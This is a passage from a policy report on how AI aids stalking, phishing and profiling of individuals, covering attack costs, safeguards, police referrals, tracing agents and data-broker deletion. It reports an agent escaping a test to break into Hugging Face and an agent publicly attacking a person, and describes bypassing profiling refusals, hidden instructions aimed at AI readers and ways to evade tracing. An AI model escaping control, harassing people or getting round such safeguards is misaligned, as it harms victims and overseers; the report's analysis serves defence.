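AI supplied material in eight of the 11 cases and encouragement in two. In five, offenders used AI, or tried to use it, to gather facts about a target. But in three of those five the facts were public, and none of the published accounts describes a vulnerability that the model had inferred. The user in the "cyber special operations" case gave no detail about what the profiling found. Only the case involving stolen browsing data clearly shows AI drawing inferences from private information. The cases therefore offer little evidence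 that offenders use AI to find hidden vulnerabilities, but they do show some interest in using it for research.

In most of the other cases, the offender had an easier source of information. Doe's stalker and Strahler had been in relationships with their victims, Dadig followed women in person, and the scammers waited for people to answer an advertisement. The court cases from before capable AI are much the same, with offenders reading about a vulnerability or buying the information.

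The record may also understate how often offenders use AI for research compared with writing, because writing is easier to detect. Doe could show OpenAI the reports that her stalker had sent. If he had also asked ChatGPT what her weak points were, neither she nor the people who received the reports would have known. Prosecutors learned about Dadig's use of ChatGPT largely because he talked about it. Staff at an AI company are also more likely to be suspicious of a threatening letter than of a question about where somebody works, which looks like thousands of innocent ones.

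AI companies also see only how people use the companies' own products. The Chinese user's campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and the teams did their profiling with models that nobody monitors. An offender who wanted to dig into a victim's private life would have good reason to use such a model too. Companies also choose which of the cases they find to publish, and they are more likely to include an organised network with a memorable name than a man who looks up his former wife. None of the stalkers in the table became publicly known through a threat report.

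Courts have also had little opportunity to deal with anyone who used the newer agents that can search for a person unaided, because investigations and prosecutions take months or years. Doe's stalker used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since retired, and Dadig's offences ended in November 2025. The attack on Shambaugh became known quickly because the agent published it and named him. If the agent had only passed what it found to its operator, Shambaugh would probably never have known.

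## How much does AI add to what an attacker could already do?

Few court cases show what offenders gain from AI, but researchers have measured what some attacks cost with and without it. Those costs give a rough idea of how much AI helps attackers and help explain why so few people were ever targeted.

### Why most people were not worth attacking

In 2010, nearly two billion people used the internet and many neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction came to harm each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2010) explained this by arguing that most attackers need to make a profit. Some attacks, such as spam, are scalable, so adding more victims costs almost nothing. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

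One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it just broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent that much on targeted attacks, each taking an hour of minimum-wage work, could attack 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, she would need to make about 900,000 times as much per person as the spammer made per email.

Targeting improves the odds by far less than that. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a targeted one, which is 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims worth far more than average. Wealth and fame are concentrated in a few people and easy to see, so she goes after those people and ignores almost everyone else.

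A second Microsoft report, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it might occasionally get a thief into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the thief could steal with them. This is the practical obscurity that Lermen and colleagues describe, put in terms of the attacker's costs and returns.

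### Depth and breadth together

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models change the economics of cyberattacks. Attackers previously had to choose between studying one valuable victim closely and attacking millions of people in the same way. Ransomware, for example, locks every victim's files and demands payment. Some victims have a secret on their computer that they would pay much more to protect, but reading a million people's messages to find it would have cost criminals too much. A language model might do that reading cheaply.

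Carlini and colleagues used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, although the researchers had not asked about affairs and it had to combine clues from many messages.

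The method was still too expensive to use widely. Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, and no other model Carlini and colleagues tried found the affair reliably. They also had a model search a million web pictures for private financial documents, at about one cent per picture. Only 12 contained any, so each one cost more than $800 to find. They expected falling prices to solve this problem. GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

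AI has already made personalized phishing cheap enough to be profitable in more situations. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write a tailored email by hand, while their AI system did both for about four cents. They then estimated hourly profits under six combinations of local wages and the share of clicks that lead to a payment. Human experts would make money in one of the six, and the fully automated system in five.

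These profit estimates are probably too high. Heiding and colleagues took the share of clicks that pay off from legitimate marketing, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They also estimated that building the system took $16,120 worth of an engineer's time, so an attacker would have to target between about 2,900 and 54,000 people to recover the cost. An AI agent could now write much of that software, which would lower those numbers.

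Even at four cents per person, tailoring would not be profitable for every target. The spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Making it 4.5 times as successful would have added less than three thousandths of a cent, so a spammer who paid four cents to research each recipient would lose almost all of it. The people newly at risk are those who have some savings, but not enough to have justified half an hour of a criminal's time.

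Cheap human labour can also delay attackers' switch to AI. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust by text message. A model could do much of this work, and all 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. But none described a compound that had automated the whole job, and insiders said forced labour still cost less.

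### Attackers who do not need a profit

Both arguments are about money. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley separates financial attacks from non-financial ones and leaves open who is most at risk from the second kind. He mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent hours getting into his accounts and then erased several of his devices. They took no money, and Herley doubts they could have made much if they had tried, but the attack still worked if their aim was to hurt Honan.

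A stalker doesn't need to make a profit. Liam Youens paid $154 for information about Amy Boyer and expected to earn nothing from it. Being an unprofitable target never protected Boyer, so a lower price would have made little difference to her. Cheaper and faster searches matter more when a stalker would otherwise have run out of money or patience.

Governments do not need to profit from their attacks, but their budgets still limit how many people they can study closely. Carlini and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to add little to what states could do, because states already had the resources for sophisticated attacks. That is convincing for an attack on one prominent dissident, but a police force that wants to study 10,000 critics closely will run short of officers. It then has to choose, as a criminal does, between studying a few people in depth and covering many people superficially.

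### How much effort AI saves

A simple calculation shows how much the attacker's starting point matters. Let f be the share of the attacker's effort that goes into learning about the target, and suppose that AI makes this part s times faster. If nothing else changes, the remaining effort is:

remaining effort = (1 − f) + f/s

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

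The profiling study by Chen and colleagues gives a rough value for s. Their agent found about 15 times as many correct facts per minute as the doctoral students when it used GPT-4o, 7 times as many with GPT-4.1, and 5 times as many with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how much total effort would fall.

| Share of effort spent learning about the target | 5 times faster | 15 times faster | Instant |
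|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 65% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 75% | 80% |

The share of effort an attacker spends on research matters much more than how much AI speeds that research up. An attacker who spends a fifth of his effort on research can save at most that fifth, however good the AI is. If AI makes research 15 times faster (s = 15), he could attack about 1.2 times as many people as before, while someone who spends four fifths of his effort on research could attack about four times as many.

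The figure of 15 is only a rough guide, because the students recorded far fewer facts from each page than the agent did. The agent using GPT-4o finished a profile only about 3.5 times as fast as a student, and the one using Gemini took longer than a student. But an agent can run unattended, so if only the attacker's own time counts, the "Instant" column may be more accurate.

Former partners usually belong near or below the top row, since they already know their victims. William Melchert-Dinkel belongs there too, because he found suicidal people quickly and then spent hours talking to them. Spear phishing belongs in the middle. When Heiding and colleagues did the work by hand for four targets, research took 23.5 of the 34 minutes, about 0.7 of the effort. A patient who knows only a surgeon's name and hospital would be near the bottom row, as would a man searching for a former partner who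 has fled.

AI can speed up other parts of an attack too. In a study by Heiding and colleagues, AI cut the time needed by 92%, even with a person checking each email. That is more than the 65% in the table because AI also wrote the emails. In the romance-scam division, conversation took far more labour than research, occupying 87% of staff. If AI made those staff 15 times as productive, the division could run with about a fifth of its people.

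### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the same people carry out the same attacks with less effort, so it cannot account for someone who would have failed without AI. For example, a man might search for his former partner for years without finding her. If an AI agent finds her in an hour, the danger she now faces matters far more than the time he saved.

AI could also bring in new offenders if the effort required, rather than a lack of motive, has been holding people back. Studies of profiling do not estimate how many new offenders there would be, so this could be AI's largest effect or a negligible one.

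AI might also help attackers choose their victims better, but Herley shows why this is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. Even a mammogram, which doctors have spent decades improving, is only about 14 times as likely to be positive in a woman with breast cancer as in one without it.

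The required ratio is the success rate the attacker needs divided by the base rate, so it falls as the vulnerability becomes more common. If one person in 100 is worth attacking, the sign needs to be only five times as common among them as among everyone else. The hypothetical medical test from earlier, which flags 90% of people with a condition and 5% of those without it, has a ratio of 18. That is enough for this second attacker but far below the 500 the first one needs. AI could also lower the required ratio by cutting the cost of attacks. If one success in 200 were enough, the first attacker would need a ratio of only 50.

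Finally, AI might make each attack do more harm, for example by tailoring the message. These effects multiply. If AI increased the number of attackers by half, doubled the number of people each of them attacked and made each attack 20% more harmful, total harm would be 3.6 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how several modest changes could combine into a large one. The increase would be smaller for stalking, because a stalker fixated on one woman would not target a second just because AI saved him time.

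### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a more complete, six-step method for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. The paper is about open-weight models, but its method works for other technologies too, and it can be applied to the man looking for a former partner in hiding.

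1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has. This man has little money but knows his victim well, and he wants her address.
2. Describe the risk that already exists. He can search the web, press her friends for information or hire an investigator.
3. Describe the existing defences. She can move, close her accounts and ask a court for a protection order.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds risk. AI agents can identify people from scattered text, but researchers mostly tested them on people who were not hiding.
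5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. She could use an agent to find out what is visible about her, but she can't control what her friends post.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One is how many men in his position search and fail today.

Someone who worries about AI profiling may be thinking of the fourth step, while a sceptic may be thinking of the second.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. The researchers also analyzed two cases themselves. In one, automatically finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They made that judgment in early 2024, and AI has become much more capable since.

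They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older software. But users could adapt an open image model to a specific person, after which even people without technical skill could produce as many images as they liked. James Strahler's crimes in Ohio are an example of the harm this can do. The fact that a harm existed before AI therefore doesn't prove that AI's marginal risk is small.

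*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made at a model's release cannot determine how much harm the model will do later, because users can weaken its protections by training it further.

### What a trial of uplift looks like

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign who gets AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet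 alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

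The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old now. Still, the result shows why testing a model alone is not enough. The models had done very well on written biology tests, but novices did not always know what to ask or notice when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

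None of the profiling and phishing studies covered so far randomly assigned some attackers to use AI and others to use a search engine. Chen and colleagues compared an agent with three doctoral students, and Heiding and colleagues randomized which email each person received.

A comparable trial could ask volunteers to find agreed facts about people who had consented to the search. Half the volunteers would have an AI agent, and the rest only a search engine. The people they searched for should include some who are careful about their privacy. Following Hong and colleagues, the researchers could record how far each volunteer got, for example whether they found the right person, found the fact and recognized that it was correct.

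Such a trial would take hours instead of weeks, but it would need many volunteers. If 10% of people using a search engine found a well-hidden fact and AI raised that to 20%, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would measure only what people can find, not how many would use it to hurt someone.

### Could attacks on single people become a catastrophe?

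An attack on one person can devastate a family without threatening a society. To cause mass deaths or lasting political damage, attackers using personalized targeting would have to reach very many people, reach a few with unusual power, or silence a government's critics.

An attacker could now send researched emails to a million people for $40,000, or four cents each. Most attacks on that scale would be frauds, which can ruin people but seldom kill them. Herley also points out that defenders notice attacks on millions of people and respond to them. Physical attacks don't scale this way, because each one needs an attacker there in person.

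Psychological pressure is a more worrying case. Unlike Melchert-Dinkel, an AI agent could hold thousands of conversations at once. Volunteers came to trust the agent in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, but that is very weak evidence about whether an agent could drive people to harm themselves. Few offenders have wanted to do this, and there is no profit in it, so the danger would come from a very small number of people, each of whom could now do more harm than before.

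An attack on a single person in a key post can have large consequences. In 2016, Russian hackers sent a phishing email to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and thousands of his emails were published during the election. Heiding and colleagues cite this as an attack whose value their profit model cannot measure. An attacker could also try to blackmail a judge or an engineer who controls part of a power grid.

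Foreign intelligence services studied important people long before AI, so AI probably adds little for states and more for small groups that lacked the resources for this research. Important institutions also try not to depend on one person, and many of their leaders have guards. AI may add most to attacks on the middle ranks, where thousands of officials and technicians have some power and little protection.

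People have long speculated about a weapon fitted to one person's biology, so that it would harm only a president, for example. Genetic data have become easier to obtain and AI is speeding up biological research. But such a weapon would still require new science and difficult laboratory work, and an assassin has far simpler options.

Repression seems the most likely way for these attacks to damage a whole society. Governments don't need to make money from the attacks, and some already have the motive and the staff. The attacks can also frighten people who were never targeted, so a government doesn't have to reach every critic. It doesn't need accurate profiles either, because a false accusation can intimidate someone as well as a true one.

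There are also reasons to doubt that AI would add much for authoritarian governments. They often have better sources than public text, and a profile does not help them arrest a critic who lives abroad. The Chinese "cyber special operations" had mixed results. How much AI would add depends on how much of their time the officers spend on research. If the 300 people said to work on these operations in one province spent four fifths of their time on research, AI that made it 15 times faster would let them do the work of nearly 1,200. If research took only a fifth of their time, they could do the work of about 370.

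## What can AI developers do?

Anyone who uses a company's AI to prepare an attack sends their requests to that company. The company can have the model refuse them, it can report the user to the police, or it can help identify the user after an attack. Refusing and reporting both depend on distinguishing an attacker's requests from other users' requests, and requests to profile someone look much the same whoever makes them.

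### Refusing to profile a person

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a draft guide by a security engineer (Rescorla, 2026), describes two ways companies get a model to refuse requests. They train the model to turn down certain requests, and they run separate filters that check what users type and what the model writes.

Chen and colleagues recorded how often models refused to profile the 30 academics in their study. A "deep-research product" here means a service that reads many web pages before it writes a report.

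| Model | No web search | With web search | Deep-research product | Researchers' own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | Not reported | 30% |

Most of these refusals protected nobody, because without web search, at most 7% of the facts the models gave were correct. With search, GPT-4o, at least, had real information to work with, and it stopped refusing.

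Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in Google's deep-research product, none when it had search and extra reasoning, and one in 30 when it ran the researchers' agent. Its refusals therefore depended more on the software around the model than on the model. Google may have added a filter to its deep-research product. An attacker blocked there could have used Perplexity's deep-research product, which never refused.

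Chen and colleagues also tested whether a standing instruction to decline privacy-related tasks would make models refuse to profile people. They tried it on four models at four stages of profiling: judging search results, extracting facts, updating the profile and drawing conclusions from it. Three of the models carried on at every stage. The fourth, GPT-4o, failed to complete about 7% of the tasks at the last stage and completed all the others. That 7% may overstate how often it refused, because the researchers counted garbled output as a successful defence. But they tested only an instruction, which is the easiest defence to add. A company might do better by training the model to refuse or by running a filter over a whole session.

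People could try to disrupt profiling by adding false facts to their own web pages, or instructions for an AI to ignore its task. In another test, this worked at most 0.23% of the time. Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages so that criminals can't hijack AI agents that read the pages. The same training may make models ignore instructions that people hide to protect themselves.

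Profiling is difficult to refuse because no single step looks harmful. Anyone might ask a model to summarize a conference page or check whether two biographies describe the same person. The whole task is often legitimate too. Journalists check their sources, employers check CVs, and a stalking victim may need to know whether the man who threatened her has moved to her town. But the stalker could ask the same question about her, and he might well describe himself as the victim.

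A company could have its model withhold only certain facts, such as a private person's home address or state of health. This would hinder legitimate users less than refusing to research anyone by name. But it would still hinder the stalking victim, and an attacker might work out the address from details the model did provide.

These models are now old, and the evidence about newer ones is indirect. In Wen and Li's tests of 2026 models, the best set-ups identified nearly half of the people, so they refused at most slightly more than half of the requests, and possibly far fewer.

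Current products refuse some requests, such as a request to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) also covers. But that user openly asked for help discrediting her, and a request like that is much easier to recognize than a harmful request for a profile.

### The case of Darren Zhou

Companies can also look for users who reveal that they intend to hurt someone. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend in March 2026, after she ended their six-month relationship. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a *USA Today* report, he described her hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men. He then described plans to rape and kill her and then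 kill himself, and later threatened her family.

According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations and its staff reviewed them. The company then reported Zhou to the FBI, which passed the records to the Palm Beach County sheriff about six days before his arrest in May.

Officers checked on the woman, who was 21. She told them she had broken up with Zhou by telephone because she was afraid of how he would react. She had kept screenshots of the harassing messages she had received since then. Detectives compared them with the chat records and found details unique to Zhou, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026).

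State prosecutors, not the US Justice Department, brought the case. On August 13, Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. He had faced up to 25 years in prison. Under the plea agreement, the judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years of probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or possess weapons.

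Nobody can know whether OpenAI's report prevented a killing. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reported that Zhou had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI's report did lead to his arrest for harassment that was already under way. The records the sheriff received contained only Zhou's side of the conversations, so they don't show whether ChatGPT calmed or encouraged him.

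Monitoring worked because Zhou stated his intention repeatedly, over about two months. He already knew where his former girlfriend spent her time, so a model that refused to look people up would have made little difference. A careful stranger might ask only where a woman works and which gym she uses, and never mention violence, so monitoring could miss him and refusing the lookups could matter more.

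### When companies tell the police

OpenAI's reviewers may contact the police if they decide that a user poses an imminent threat to other people, Gizmodo reported. The company does not refer self-harm cases to the police, according to the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That is a particular problem with stalkers, who may return to the same grievance for months.

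A policy that OpenAI (2026) put into force in January requires valid legal process before the company gives data to governments, unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

Whether a threat gets reported can depend on how strictly reviewers interpret "imminent". In 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned an account linked to a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the account did not meet its standard for referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry". oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues that the company should report credible signs of violence even when the violence is not imminent.

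In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to give the country's authorities information quickly when it makes a referral, and to get better at detecting people who repeatedly break its rules. In April 2026 it published *Our commitment to community safety*, which describes training ChatGPT to distinguish news, fiction and expressions of fear from real threats. In *Too Little, Too Late*, Harrison Dupré considered the commitments unobjectionable but overdue.

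OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). If ChatGPT still had at least 800 million users, that is at most about one referral for every four million. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year, so the company seems to contact the police much more often than the police contact it in an emergency.

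Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Even with one, outsiders could not tell from the number of referrals whether the threshold is right. They would also need to know how many of the reported users were dangerous and how many dangerous users the reviewers decided not to report. OpenAI plans to begin publishing regular reports in early 2027.

Anthropic has made referrals too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two in six weeks, one of them about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic has published no threshold for either, so users have to guess what would lead to a report.

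### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

Therapists have faced a similar problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

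Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognized the danger or should have recognized it by the standards of the profession. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or do something else. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Many US states now have some version of this duty, while others allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

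As 虎嗅网 explains, the federal Stored Communications Act lets AI companies disclose a user's messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to. No outside body supervises how they decide.

One argument for placing a similar duty on AI companies is that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. Zhou told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend was unaware of his plans. Threat assessors have long depended on attackers revealing their intentions to relatives or friends, but some attackers may now confide in a chatbot instead. A legal duty would also make it harder for a company to leave a victim's warning unanswered, as Jane Doe alleges OpenAI did with hers.

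Opponents reply that an AI company is much less able to judge danger than a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask questions. The company has only text from hundreds of millions of people, and some of that text is fiction.

Even very accurate reviewers would therefore raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 users in every million intend to attack someone, and a company correctly reports nine of them but wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the rest. For every million users, the police would receive about 100 false reports and nine true ones. With 800 million users, the company would wrongly report about 80,000 people. OpenAI makes 200 referrals a quarter, so it appears to be far more selective and probably misses some dangerous users as a result.

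Each false report could bring armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting. To find real threats, the company also has to scan everyone's conversations, including those of people who use a chatbot because they can't talk to anyone else. 虎嗅网 raises the concern that users who fear surveillance will censor themselves, making people who need help harder to notice.

A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* raised a similar objection about therapy, and some evidence supports it. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of states can't rule out other explanations, and AI users may not react to monitoring as patients react to these laws.

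Warning the victim directly would also be difficult, because the company would first have to find her. If a user mentioned only a first name and a gym, the company would have to profile him and the people around him to work out who he meant. The police are better placed to find her, and they can also protect her.

These objections count more against a duty to search for threats than against a duty to act on what a company already knows. Once a reviewer has read a detailed plan to kill a particular woman, or the woman herself has sent in evidence, a false alarm is much less likely. This narrower duty would have covered Doe's report without any extra scanning. But it would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they could avoid the duty that way. Lawmakers could set a minimum standard for monitoring, but that would bring back the concerns about surveillance.

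### Tracing an agent to the person running it

When an AI agent harasses someone, the victim may not know whom to report. Scott Shambaugh could read the blog post in which an agent attacked him, but he couldn't see who was running the agent. The company that supplies an agent's model has logs that link every request to a customer's account, but they don't include what the agent did elsewhere.

*Who Owns This Agent?*, first published in May 2026, describes a case in which even a technology company was in the victim's position. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack but learned where it came from only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's.

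The paper proposes a way to bring the two kinds of evidence together.

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example in a reply to one of its messages, and notes the time.
3. The authority asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the content.
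4. A company that finds a match identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the police the customer's details if they have the legal authority to ask for them.

The simplest content to plant is a made-up reference number. This works if the person running the agent isn't trying to hide, but software that rewords messages before they reach the model would remove the number. For operators who are trying to hide, the researchers use a random combination of ordinary features, such as a writer's mood, habits and choice of topic. Each feature is common, but few other conversations at that moment will contain the same combination, and it can survive rewording.

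The researchers tested this on artificial conversations. They chose five features from a list of 30 and counted a conversation as a match if it contained at least three of them.

| What the operator does to avoid tracing | Marked conversations that matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| Rewords every message | 83% |
| Knows the list and rewrites every feature on it | 19% |

The method held up better with nine features. Rewriting every feature on the list reduced the share of matches only from 100% to 85%. The rewriting also doubled the messages' length and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers. Losing those details would hamper a fraudster who has to keep track of names and sums of money, but would hardly matter to someone whose agent only sends abuse.

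False matches are also a problem. In the test with five features, 1.5% of unmarked conversations matched by chance. If 10,000 conversations were under way at the time, about 150 innocent ones would match along with the guilty one. If the authority repeated the procedure with new features and the errors were independent, only about two innocent conversations would match both times. The researchers intend the result as a list for a company's staff to investigate, not as proof.

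Tracing works only if the agent uses a model that a company hosts and logs. The agent also has to read something the authority has planted, so the method suits an agent that keeps contacting its victim. If an agent quietly collects a woman's old posts and passes them to the man looking for her, she may never have a reason to ask for a trace.

### Which harms company policies cover

The main American developers forbid much of this conduct in their usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 bar users from profiling or monitoring others through their private information without permission, and from exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bars harassment, and tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Google's policy of December 2024 also bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. A company can close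 an account for breaking these rules, but its staff or software must first detect the violation.

Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test new models for and what they will do if a model has them. These documents deal with much larger harms. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and leaves persuasion to the company's other policies. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, gave harm on a similar scale as an example of catastrophe.

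Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to covering personalized harm targeting because it includes harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but only if the expected harm is on a severe scale.

Harm to one person, even a murder, does not reach any of these thresholds, though a huge fraud or a government's campaign against its critics might. Such high thresholds make sense in documents about catastrophes, but as a result, none of these versions requires a developer to test, before releasing a new model, how well it can profile a private person.

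### Attackers who avoid the safeguards

Rescorla doubts that developers can stop capable misusers. He considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but expects attackers to keep finding ways around them. Developers cannot check every case in advance, because users can phrase a request in endless ways and a model may respond differently to the same words.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. Users who run one on their own computer can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model not to refuse requests. Rescorla notes that versions without refusals are already widely available and that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it. In his view, safeguards can at best force well-funded attackers to use slightly weaker models and pay for their own computing. He therefore wants policymakers to focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

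Much of the evidence on profiling supports him. Open-weight models were among the best in Wen and Li's identification test, and the Chinese "cyber special operations" reportedly relied on them. Developers can try to make an open model less dangerous by leaving material such as advanced virology out of its training data. That wouldn't work for profiling, which mostly requires a model to read ordinary text and draw sensible conclusions from it.

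However, Rescorla's argument is about sophisticated, well-funded attackers, and many stalkers are neither. Zhou described his plans to one of the most closely monitored chatbots in the world, and Brett Dadig called the same chatbot his therapist. People like them want someone to talk to as well as a tool, and they may not think about who else can read the conversation. Monitoring could catch some of them for years to come, no matter how good open models become.

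Refusals may also deter impulsive people who give up when the first attempt fails. But no study of profiling has measured how many people a refusal stops and how many try another product. If ChatGPT refused every question about a former partner, a man like Zhou might move to a model that nobody monitors, and OpenAI would lose the chance to report him. A company might learn more by answering harmless questions and watching for threats, but it would then risk helping an attacker who never makes a threat.

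Even an attacker with an unrestricted open model needs information about the victim. The model has to get it from search engines, social media sites and data brokers, which the model's developer does not control.

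## What can the law, platforms and holders of data do?

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal details, usually about people they have never dealt with. Deleting those details protects people whichever AI model an attacker uses, because no model can find an address that nobody publishes or sells. Deletion obstructs two of the five steps: learning the vulnerability and, if the broker sells addresses, reaching the person.

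### Deleting what brokers hold

California's Delete Act of 2023 is the strongest US law of this kind. It created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), a state website where residents can tell every registered data broker to delete their data. The site opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start acting on requests on August 1. According to Mondaq, four states regulate data brokers, but only California lets people reach every registered broker with one request.

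CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), a guide from California's privacy regulator, explains that the site turns each detail a person enters, such as an email address, into a code. The same detail always produces the same code, so more than 600 brokers can encode their own records and look for matches without seeing the original request. They must delete matching records within 45 days. The method can miss a record if the broker has only an old email address or a misspelled name.

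Brokers get data from many sources, so they could easily reacquire records they have deleted. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, explains that brokers must delete anything they reacquire and may not sell new information about anyone who has filed a deletion request. Brokers can refuse a request if an exemption applies, but they must report the refusal to the regulator. The law does not cover public records such as voter rolls.

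A broker that ignores deletion requests faces a fine of $200 per request per day, according to the law firm Fenwick. If it held data on 500,000 registered people and deleted none, it could owe $100 million a day. CalPrivacy (2026) counted more than 300,000 registrations two months before the August deadline, and MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported more than 500,000 by August 25, still only a little over 1% of Californians.

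According to Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?*, the regulator reported in August that only about 30% of brokers had begun processing requests. The figure may be low partly because brokers have to check the site only once every 45 days. A person who registers just after a broker's check could therefore wait about 90 days for a deletion, which is a long time for someone in danger.

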